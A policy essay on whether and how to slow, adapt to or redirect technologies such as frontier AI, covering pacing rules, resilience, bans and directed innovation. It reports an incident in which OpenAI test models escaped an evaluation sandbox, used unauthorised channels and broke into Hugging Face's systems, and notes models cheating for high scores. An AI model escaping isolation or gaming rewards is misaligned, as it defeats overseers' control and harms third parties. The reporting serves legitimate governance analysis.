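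The calculation assumes that the Chinese companies get no more chips than they have now, and that the past relationship between computing power and capability continues. Anthropic reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90 to 99 percent. If such safeguards hold, American companies have more room to slow down, though Anthropic expects people to find ways around the safeguards.

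The effects of a slowdown also depend on which kind the government chooses. If companies delay the public release of their models, Chinese developers have less to learn from, so the real lead may not shrink. But capabilities continue to grow inside the American companies, so the danger of recursive self-improvement remains. A waiting period on internal use addresses that danger but could shrink the lead. If a company released a model on the first day of the wait, a Chinese developer could start learning from it before the company's own researchers were allowed to use it. Combining the two rules would prevent this, but companies would lose revenue.

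None of this allows for a delay of many years, which Lifland thinks is necessary to make the risk very small. A lead of six or even twelve months is too short for that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could achieve most of what is needed, though he also wants coordination with China and tighter controls on chip exports. How much the United States can achieve alone therefore depends on how long the safety problem takes to solve, which nobody knows.

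Theft could end the lead at any time. In a podcast that Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano warns that the leading laboratories are not secure enough, and Mowshowitz thinks a model cannot be protected from a state once it runs in commercial data centres around the world. He is much less worried about rivals catching up through their own research. Better security would therefore make a later slowdown safer, and companies can work on it without an agreement.

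### Checking that a slowdown is real

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, so no outsider can confirm that it moved. The blog's author still believes that something moved, because Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But the prospectus does not show whether employees follow the 14-day rule.

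Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside the company, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. With an employee's access, they could see what staff are using the newest model for. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised this access, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz writes that they have not fully granted it because they want to protect their trade secrets. Christiano complained in Toronto that companies still hold the crucial information. METR's researchers spent weeks with Anthropic's private data but could not publish it, so readers have to trust their summary.

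Regulators also need something they can measure. In *ModelTalk*, a ChinaTalk podcast discussion from September, the writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred the idea of pacing to a pause. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would face this problem. Waiting time and computing power are easier to measure, but they only approximate the danger.

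Checking is even harder between countries. Carlsmith thinks inspectors can monitor chips far more easily than research on algorithms, the methods that make better use of chips. As algorithms improve, any computing power that inspectors miss becomes more dangerous. Suppose a secret project has 5 percent of the computing power that a dangerous model requires today. If better algorithms halved the requirement every year, the project would have enough in a little over four years. The project would need the latest algorithms, so restrictions on research and publication would give inspectors more time. But Carlsmith expects those restrictions to be the hardest to enforce.

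Carlsmith also distinguishes an agreement that only stops progress, which he calls red-lighting, from one that can later approve further steps, which he calls green-lighting. Green-lighting needs an international body to judge whether a new system is safe. The body could hardly do so without seeing algorithms and other secrets that rival countries want to keep from each other. An agreement could start with red-lighting alone and leave approval for later. But Carlsmith warns that if the halt does not hold everywhere for long, the parties may have to work out quickly how to approve further steps.

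### Capture and concentrated power

Critics suspect that large AI companies want strict rules because smaller competitors could not afford to follow them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then in charge of White House AI policy, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, sincerely believe their warnings. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios predicted in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that the accusation would return.

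A sincere person can still propose a rule that helps their company, so the rule's design is better evidence of whom it favors than the person's motive. Mandatory audits and embedded evaluators have fixed costs, which a large company can bear more easily than a new one. But a waiting period for models that are significantly better than earlier ones mostly slows whichever company is ahead. A leading company that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to choose such a rule.

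Amodei also says that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas, and that companies which comply should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. An industry seeking protection would normally oppose both. Mowshowitz agrees with both points but doubts that the proposed risk reports would restrain a company that treated them as paperwork. A weak rule could then help the large companies by making them look safe without changing what they do.

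Carlsmith worries that an international regime that limits who may build advanced AI, and approves each further step, tends to concentrate development in a few projects. Whoever controls those projects could become far more powerful than everyone else. Fist and Khan see a similar danger in rapid automation, because a company may keep using a much better model than the public can get. Restraint could narrow that gap or make it official policy, depending on who is allowed to continue development.

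### Using the time

A delay would allow time for fairly well-defined security work. Companies could isolate computers, replace vulnerable software and watch for intruders, and outside experts could test the result. Evaluators could also build evaluations that models do not recognise as tests.

Progress on alignment is harder to predict. Christiano says current training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the available fixes is reliable yet. Amodei believes a year or two of work on current models would help a great deal. Lifland doubts a year or two would be enough to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI did much of the research.

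The three mechanisms handle this uncertainty differently. A waiting period ends on a fixed date unless an agency extends it, even if no one has learned anything. A threshold tied to safety evidence has no fixed date, so a company that wastes the time waits longer. But this threshold requires an evaluator with the ability to recognise good evidence, which OpenAI's testers lacked in August. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz asks how the company would find that out.

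## The case for adapting as technologies spread

Slowing dangerous developments requires someone to recognise the danger before a technology is in wide use, and advocates of adaptation doubt that anyone can do this reliably. They argue that a technology's consequences come from its use, which spreads slowly. They therefore think governments should concentrate on how people deploy a technology and how well society can absorb the harm, and much less on what researchers invent.

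### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge's answer to his own dilemma was an early version of this view. He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that error is unavoidable and the political scientist Charles Lindblom's preference for small steps that the people affected can challenge. As Genus and Stirling reconstruct his argument, he judged whether a decision was correctable by how quickly people could discover a mistake and by the cost of fixing it, or "control cost". When nobody could estimate that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, because less money would be lost if they failed.

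Flexibility usually costs something. Suppose an electricity company can build one large plant for $10 billion or ten small ones for $1.2 billion each, at a rate of one a year. If demand grows as forecast, the small plants cost $2 billion more. But if the company learns after three years that it needs no more capacity, it has spent $3.6 billion on small plants instead of committing $10 billion to the large one. On average, the small plants are cheaper if the chance of that happening is more than about 24 percent.

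Planners may never discover the mistake, because of what Collingridge called the hedging circle. They fear shortages, so they assume demand will grow a lot and build large plants to meet it. Consumers then get used to plentiful electricity and use more of it, which seems to confirm the forecast. Throughout this process, investing in efficiency looks riskier than building plants.

Collingridge also distrusted decisions that rest on a few experts. In the 1930s, the findings of one leading authority on lead in the environment came to set the safe exposure limit, and the limit was wrong. Collingridge wanted experts to disagree openly and public scrutiny to continue after a technology is established.

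Genus and Stirling see two weaknesses in this approach. Small steps are poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which need large changes quickly, although many small steps can add up. Collingridge also does not explain how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them influence over those who profit from it.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for adapting to AI. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control, whose effects will depend on institutions as well as on the technology. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

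*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes innovation, which turns AI methods into products, from adoption, the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Both stages fall between the invention of the methods and their diffusion. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, uses programming as an example. Language models are the method and an AI code editor is the product. The early adopters are individuals who make simple apps with it, and a later stage of adaptation might bring software tailored to each person.

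Narayanan and Kapoor expect limits on the speed of every stage. Research slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected the neural networks on which today's AI depends. Product development slows when mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put large numbers of cars on the road while the software still drove poorly.

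Adoption is slow where errors hurt people. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, by which time a warning was of little use. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 kinds of system that predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. These are unusually sensitive decisions, so the review is better evidence about courts and hospitals than about office work. For ordinary businesses, they rely more on the need to reorganise work, as factories did for electric motors.

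They therefore expect the economic effects to take decades even if AI methods improve extremely quickly. They also think benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the pace of research matters less than how organisations use the results. They exclude military AI from this analysis.

Competition could still push companies into a race to deploy unsafe products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulation has ended such races in many industries, and that self-driving companies with weak safety records have generally done worse in the market. Cruise, for example, fell behind Waymo after losing its licence. But they concede that social media went differently. Social harms are much harder to trace to a recommendation algorithm than crashes are to a car, and regulators were slow to act.

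### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use "resilience" to mean acting now to become better at dealing with unexpected developments. They contrast it with non-proliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They reject that approach because it concentrates AI in a few companies and makes everyone's safety depend on one barrier.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of misuse is phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so making it refuse would also block honest users. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would use similar defences against AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. They add that organisations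 normally require a system to perform well in minor tasks before trusting it with important ones.

They admit that policymakers cannot easily compromise between the two approaches. Supporting open-source AI would spread power and strengthen resilience, but it would also make it easier for somebody to release a dangerous system if superintelligence is possible and hard to control.

In May 2026 they answered the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their argument about jobs but not about safety. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* makes clear that slow diffusion supports only the economic part of their argument, since attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change. Their argument about misuse depends on the offence-defence balance and on how much governments invest in resilience.

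Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers, programs that bombard software with unusual inputs to expose flaws, to show that defenders can benefit from powerful tools. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match. Although anyone could download them, they became standard tools of defence. But Kapoor and Narayanan recall that teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines in the early years of the internet. They do not expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies.

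They accept some restrictions. Testing models before release could give defenders extra time, and they regard controls on chip exports as modest. They object to extraordinary interventions, which restrict people on the basis of expected harm, burden companies that are not the attackers, or bypass the normal legislative process. They think AI non-proliferation would need more and more of these interventions, because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium.

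They also explain why governments have done so little about resilience. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and schools to act on the advice. A president can restrict a few AI companies without the help of most of these groups. This is a problem for the adaptation school, because a policy that works only with competent government may fail for the same reason that governments have neglected it.

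Two other statements qualify the original essay. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote on their blog, AI as Normal Technology, that they should have been clearer that resilience is valuable against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes. They also said that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title. In May 2026, they and three colleagues acknowledged mounting evidence that AI agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help. The original essay had treated unreliable agents as a major obstacle to useful products, and that obstacle may be shrinking.

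### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to find adaptive policies. It divides the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Policies on development and diffusion change the capability or who can get it. Adaptation takes both as given and acts on the last three steps, by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its wider impact.

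Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs if the criminal gets into the company's files, and the impact follows if a foreign state buys the designs and builds the weapon. To avoid the attack, the company can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments can make punishment more likely. To defend against it, the company can train staff to spot fake emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. To limit the impact, it can keep some misleading documents among the real ones. Governments can also give engineers less reason to work for the foreign state, since documents are often little use without people who know how to apply them.

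The expected damage from attacks is the number of attacks, multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the loss from each success. If a company receives 1,000 fraudulent emails a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500,000 loss, the expected damage is $5 million. Halving all three numbers reduces it to $625,000. But if AI then lets criminals send ten times as many emails, the expected damage rises to $6.25 million, more than before the company did anything, so adaptation has to keep pace with the threat.

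Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting. Society has to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, carry them out and measure whether they work. They warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can complete this cycle. Effective action on smoking, for example, came decades after its harms were widely understood. They therefore treat adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI capabilities, and recommend releasing new models in stages to give society more time to adapt.

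### Using the adaptation window

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner discusses how to use that time. She agrees with advocates of non-proliferation that terrorists may eventually use AI to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, and that society isn't ready. But she thinks trying to keep such AI from spreading indefinitely would be oppressive and ineffective.

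Her argument depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed level of capability. Building the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, so governments can watch the few companies able to do it. But reproducing what an earlier model could do keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least an estimated $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Somebody who wants to attack a power grid only needs a model good enough for the attack.

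Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end by watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She would use the adaptation window, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for a capability before it becomes available to almost anyone. Power grid operators could strengthen their security, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and plan how to recover from a major attack. Many of these measures don't require AI.

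Governments can gain time to prepare by delaying a capability's spread or by forecasting the capability sooner. If evaluators foresee a dangerous capability six months before a frontier model has it, and it becomes widely available a year after the frontier model has it, defenders have eighteen months to prepare. If hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable computers, delaying open release by six more months would give them enough time. Toner supports delays of this kind, so her disagreement with moderate advocates of non-proliferation is mostly about how long restrictions should last.

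She doesn't claim that adaptation will necessarily be enough. Somebody might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to adapt. Several threats might also arrive within a few years. And her argument covers only misuse. People have long dealt with criminals using new tools, but they have no experience of machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against those.

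### The intrusion into Hugging Face

A technology that acts by itself may do harm before anyone has adopted it, and software can reach millions of people through an update they did not choose. Narayanan and Kapoor consider an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data everywhere. They think such concentrated control would be a bigger problem than the accident. They would prevent that concentration through decentralisation, which doesn't help if an agent escapes from a laboratory.

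In July 2026, several models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

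This happened during testing. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The agents also lacked the safeguards and automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a released agent would behave this way.

The incident does show that a technology can cause harm before it spreads. The prototype was not a product and had no customers, and Hugging Face had not chosen to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected organisations to test systems in minor roles before giving them access to anything important, but here the agents gained that access during the test. A non-proliferation policy that covered only released models would not have helped either.

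The adaptation school can reply that ordinary security still matters, whoever the attacker is. Better isolation might have kept the agents off the internet, and Hugging Face might have kept them out with stronger defences. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, draws a similar lesson and wants all companies to rethink how they secure AI agents. The phrase "normal accident" also suggests an engineering problem. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined it for failures that are bound to happen eventually in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another.

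Like Wildavsky's case for learning from mistakes, this reply applies only to accidents that people survive. It also requires rules that apply before deployment. A law on AI products would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell, but a law on how companies isolate and monitor their tests would have. Narayanan and Kapoor generally want regulators to focus on the use of AI, but they make an exception for transparency requirements, which could cover such tests.

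## Can anyone change the order or pace of technology?

The adaptation school's approach requires little control over what researchers invent. The other four views assume that governments, companies or donors can speed up or delay at least some technologies. Technological determinists doubt this because they think earlier discoveries and the laws of nature largely determine the path of technology.

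Simultaneous invention is good evidence for technological determinism. Edison in the United States and Swan in England both produced a carbon-filament lamp in 1879. Sandberg writes that this happens when the preconditions are in place and many people want the result. People can want an invention long before the preconditions exist. Emanuel Swedenborg saw in 1714 that a heavier-than-air flying machine would need an engine powerful enough for its weight, but nobody had one for nearly two centuries.

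Competition strengthens the determinists' case, because a company or state that would rather wait may go ahead if it expects its rivals to do so. Even a mistaken expectation can have this effect. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who write that technology may not drive history but that "the fact that influential people believe that it does has real consequences".

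If determinists are right, closing one laboratory would delay a technology very little, because another laboratory would soon develop it. A ban in one country would mostly move the work abroad, and extra money would achieve little until the technology's preconditions exist.

Others think the order of inventions depends on accidents and choices. They can point to inventions that arrived long after they became possible. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives the example of the flying shuttle, which sped up weaving. It appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. In England, investors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Babbage's calculating machine was not built for more than a century and a half, although Sandberg notes that the workshops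 of Babbage's time could probably have made its parts precisely enough.

Early choices can also determine which options are easy to pursue later, an effect called path dependence. Maas suggests that AI based on neural networks may have been delayed by decades because early funding and hardware favoured a rival approach that used symbols and rules. If technological development depends on early choices in this way, a modest intervention at the right time could change the order in which technologies arrive, and the effects could last.

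The historian Thomas P. Hughes combined the two positions in his theory of technological momentum. He argued that society shapes a young technology, but that a mature one becomes hard to redirect because so many organisations, skills and investments depend on it. If he is right, the same intervention will achieve much more early than late. In Collingridge's dilemma, too, intervention is easier early, but nobody yet knows which changes to make.

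### Attempts to hold technology back

Sandberg reviews many attempts to ban or restrict a technology and finds that they can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or has an obvious use, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties are involved. The table applies these conditions to six of his cases.

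| Technology | Large, visible facilities? | Demand | Who could enforce the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong encryption | No | High | The US government, but only at its borders | Spread anyway |
| Digital audio tape for consumers | Factories | Moderate | Makers of the recorders | Industry restricted it |
| Weather modification as a weapon | Some | Low | No single body | Still not useful to armies |
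| Blinding lasers | No | Low | No single body | Wide support for the ban |
| Human reproductive cloning | No | Very low | National governments | Bans have held |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | High in some states | Powerful states, through political pressure | Limited spread |

Encryption met none of the conditions. In the 1990s the US government used export controls to try to keep advanced encryption from criminals and foreign powers. But encryption is a set of algorithms, and people could easily send the code abroad over the growing internet. Governments could not keep the general principles of nuclear weapons secret either, but they could restrict the raw materials, industrial processes and key components that a bomb requires. Sandberg thinks political pressure has done more than law to hold back nuclear weapons.

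Governments gave up little in three of the successes. Cloud seeding in the Vietnam War had been limited and unreliable before a 1977 convention prohibited the military use of weather modification. Demand for human cloning was very low. Armies have also shown little interest in blinding lasers, which a 1995 protocol banned, and some have developed lasers that dazzle people, which may partly get round the protocol. This ban looks more impressive than the other two because the International Committee of the Red Cross thought production was imminent and called the protocol the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest before its use in battle.

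A restriction on one product may look successful while people get the same result another way. The music industry prevented consumers from using digital audio tape recorders to make high-fidelity copies, but people later copied music over the internet, and file sharing has survived lawsuits around the world.

Research and commercial development are easier to hold back than illegal use. Researchers usually work openly for organisations that want to obey the law, and they need grants and a good reputation. Bans on recreational drugs drastically reduced scientific research into their effects, while criminals went on inventing new drugs and new ways to make them. The United States can also impose secrecy orders on patents that might harm national security, including some on the laser enrichment of uranium. These orders reduced later invention and commercial use even after the government lifted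 them. Cutting off public money has a weaker effect when others are willing to pay. When Congress stopped federal funding for most research on embryonic stem cells in 1996, private funders continued to support it and several states later offered money too.

No ban in Sandberg's survey worked completely, which is one reason he doubts that bans can contain deadly technologies that are cheap and easy to hide. For less extreme dangers, an imperfect ban may still keep the number of users small. For example, states and a few individuals have used chemical weapons despite the treaties, but these weapons could be far more widespread.

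### Technologies that nobody wanted enough

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more analysis. They include radiological weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. He thinks historians undercount restraint because an unbuilt weapon leaves little trace. People may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, when in fact it was dropped because of a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between officials.

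When people abandon an unattractive technology, that is little evidence of whether they could resist an attractive one. Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It was never built, but it is hard to think of a target that would have required it. Costs and safety worries ended work on nuclear-powered aircraft. Maas says that electric cars lost their early share of the American market because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring, but a simpler explanation is that the batteries of the time gave electric cars a short range.

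Even a perfect list of successes would not give a success rate, because it would leave out the failed attempts. If three-quarters of Maas's 160 cases turned out to be unattractive technologies, 40 would remain. That would be an impressive record if people had seriously tried to hold back 50 technologies, but a poor one if they had tried with 500.

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

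Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that it could provide benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. No country has deployed it, and climate scientists and activists have prevented even small experiments. Part of the restraint came from a taboo among scientists, which the editor of a major climate journal broke (in 2006, according to AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*). The number of papers on the subject then grew more than twentyfold in about two years. A few respected scientists can therefore greatly slow research in a young field, but it may take only one of them to end that restraint.

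Nuclear power was restrained after it had become an established technology. AI Impacts attributes a tenfold increase in American construction costs to safety oversight. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity lowered the cost per kilowatt by the same fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely. Andreessen and Collier regard this as a terrible mistake. If the mistake was as large as they think, it is also strong evidence that societies can slow a valuable technology for decades, which counts against the claim that slowing AI is impossible. The restraint was local, however, since France kept building reactors while Italy banned them.

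AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that much of the benefit would have gone to society as a whole. A power company does not earn the full value of cleaner air, and no single country would keep all the gains from a cooler planet. The people who made the decision may therefore have been far less tempted than the total benefits suggest.

### Attempts to speed technology up

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme probably brought the atomic bomb and the moon landing forward by a decade or more. Sandberg considers them poor models for policy because each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race. Solar power, replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals and Covid-19 vaccines are more useful examples.

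The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings reduce it by almost 90 percent. The price falls because workers gain experience, firms standardise their designs, and suppliers improve. If shipments grow exponentially, the price falls exponentially over time.

This pattern makes early support unusually effective. Going from 1,000 modules to 2,000 lowers the price by the same percentage as going from 1 million to 2 million, but a government has to pay for only 1,000 more modules instead of a million. Governments supported solar power when it was much too expensive to compete, at first partly because they feared that fossil fuels would run out. The pattern does not prove that their purchases caused all of the fall in price, because lower prices also increase sales. We also notice technologies that became cheap more readily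 than those that received subsidies and disappeared.

Covid-19 vaccines arrived much faster than earlier vaccines. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. Governments had ordered doses before the trials ended, so manufacturers could risk preparing for production early. But researchers had already spent many years on the underlying methods, and the same money would probably have achieved far less in 1980. This fits Sandberg's view that a research effort is most likely to solve a problem when it improves a standard technical core that already exists.

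Some steps were harder to hurry. AI Impacts thinks deliberately infecting volunteers in trials might have brought the vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran such a trial for Covid-19 until regulators had approved several vaccines tested by traditional methods. Pharmaceutical companies had plenty of money, but medical ethics and review boards stood in the way.

Governments sped up alternatives to ozone-depleting chemicals by restricting the chemicals. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed countries to cutting production of CFCs, so chemical companies knew that refrigerator makers would need a substitute. It helped that fairly few companies produced CFCs and that their customers did not mind which gas kept food cold. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those as well. Even so, the order changed as intended,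 because substitutes spread before CFCs had destroyed the ozone layer.

### Why researchers favour the leading field

Economists have a theory of how taxes and subsidies change what people invent. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable and fossil energy. Each year, scientists choose which kind of technology to improve. A successful scientist improves an existing machine by a fixed percentage, and that improvement is worth more when the machine is already good and many people use it.

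The expected profit from clean research, relative to dirty research, is

(η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1 − α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d)

Here *c* stands for clean and *d* for dirty, η is the chance that a research project succeeds, *p* is the price of the input, *L* is the number of workers who produce it, and *A* is the current level of the technology. How much machines contribute to production compared with labour is measured by α. The price term favours the less advanced field, because its product is scarcer and more expensive. The other two terms usually favour the more advanced field, which has better machines to build on and more workers to use them.

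Which field researchers choose depends on how easily customers can replace one input with the other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If ε is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers prefer the more advanced field. For small improvements and equal chances of success, the ratio of profits from clean research to profits from dirty research is approximately (A_c / A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)). Suppose α is one third, ε is 3, and clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology. Clean research then earns about 40 percent as much as dirty research, so scientists improve dirty technology and the gap grows. If clean technology were twice as advanced, clean research would earn about 2.5 times as much, and scientists would choose it without any help.

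A temporary subsidy can therefore have a permanent effect. In the example, the government has to make clean research about 2.5 times as profitable at first, but a smaller boost is enough as clean technology catches up. If research improves the chosen technology by 4 percent a year, clean technology catches up after about 18 years, and the government can end the subsidy. If the government waits ten years, dirty technology keeps improving, and catching up then takes about 28 years. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore favour early, strong intervention, even though their model's long-run results are optimistic.

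They would combine the research subsidy with a carbon tax, using the tax to reduce pollution now and the subsidy to change what people invent. A tax alone could do both, but it would have to be higher and would distort the economy more.

A temporary subsidy is enough only if the inputs are strong substitutes, which means ε of at least 1/(1 − α), or 1.5 in the example. With weaker substitutes, a temporary subsidy still redirects research, but use of the dirty input keeps growing, so the government has to intervene permanently. If the inputs are complements, which people use together, researchers concentrate on whichever is behind, and a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on their choices.

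This difference matters for protective technologies because some replace a dangerous technology, as clean cars can replace dirty ones, while others work alongside it, as brakes do with an engine. The model's logic suggests that a temporary push may be enough for a good substitute, while safety and defensive technologies may need support for as long as the danger lasts.

### Fuel prices and car patents

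Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, tested the theory on the car industry. They classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out trivial inventions, they used only those with patents in Europe, Japan and the United States, which left 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions from 1978 to 2005. Their main estimates cover 3,412 firms and individuals from 1986 to 2005.

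Aghion and colleagues calculated a separate fuel price for each patent holder, because many other things change at the same time as the world price of fuel, which would have made a simple comparison with patents unconvincing. They weighted each country's price by the firm's share of patents there and gave larger economies more weight. A firm with two-thirds of its earlier patents in the United States and one-third in Germany would respond mainly to American prices. The weights used patents filed between 1965 and 1985, so later inventions could not affect them. Because fuel taxes vary a great deal between countries, the researchers could compare firms that faced different price changes in the same year.

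A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. The estimate for clean patents is imprecise, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 2 to 17 percent. The estimate for patents that made combustion engines more efficient was between the other two, as the theory predicts, because higher fuel prices make efficiency more valuable but also give firms a reason to abandon the combustion engine.

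The study also found path dependence. A firm with 10 percent more accumulated clean patents produced about 3 percent more new ones, while the same increase in dirty patents led to 5 to 6 percent more new dirty ones. Firms also tended to follow the inventors around them, producing more clean patents and fewer dirty ones where other companies had done more clean research.

Aghion and colleagues then simulated the future from 2005. With fuel prices unchanged, the stock of clean knowledge would not catch up with the dirty stock until well after 2030. A permanent worldwide price rise of 40 percent would bring the date forward to 2020, while a rise of 10 percent would still leave it after 2030. The simulation assumes that past inventions help firms make new ones of the same kind, and without that effect the same price rise achieves much less. The effect makes it hard for firms to leave the old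 direction, but it also reinforces a new direction once they have taken it.

Public spending on research into clean transport had no statistically significant effect, which fits the theory badly because Acemoglu and colleagues consider research subsidies essential. The measure of spending may have been too crude to detect an effect, but the study provides much stronger evidence for prices than for subsidies. The result for clean patents also depends partly on hybrids. When the researchers counted hybrids as efficiency improvements instead, the effect of fuel prices on clean patents became smaller and lost statistical significance. Patents measure invention, so the study does not show how many clean cars people bought.

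Research on other industries has found similar effects. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that air conditioners became more energy-efficient after the oil price rises of the 1970s, whereas earlier inventions had mostly made them cheaper. In *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022) see "ample evidence" that innovation responds to fuel and energy prices, though they helped create the literature they review. These findings are evidence against the strong form of determinism. Competing car companies did not all pursue the same inventions regardless of policy, and competition probably made them respond faster to changes in what customers would pay for.

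### AI and synthetic biology

A technology is easier to slow if it depends on equipment that inspectors can find, few people want it, and a small number of organisations control it. It is easier to speed up if researchers already have a working method, can measure improvement, and expect somebody to buy the result. Acting early helps with both. AI and synthetic biology each have a different mix of these features.

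Demand for AI is enormous, and companies can keep much of the value they create. Maas notes that past restraint was easier when a project took a long time, had an uncertain payoff and produced nothing profitable along the way. In these cases, one institution often controlled the work, or the public disliked it. These features are weaker or absent in AI. A taboo like the one on geoengineering is also unlikely to work for AI, because so many people have already built careers in the field.

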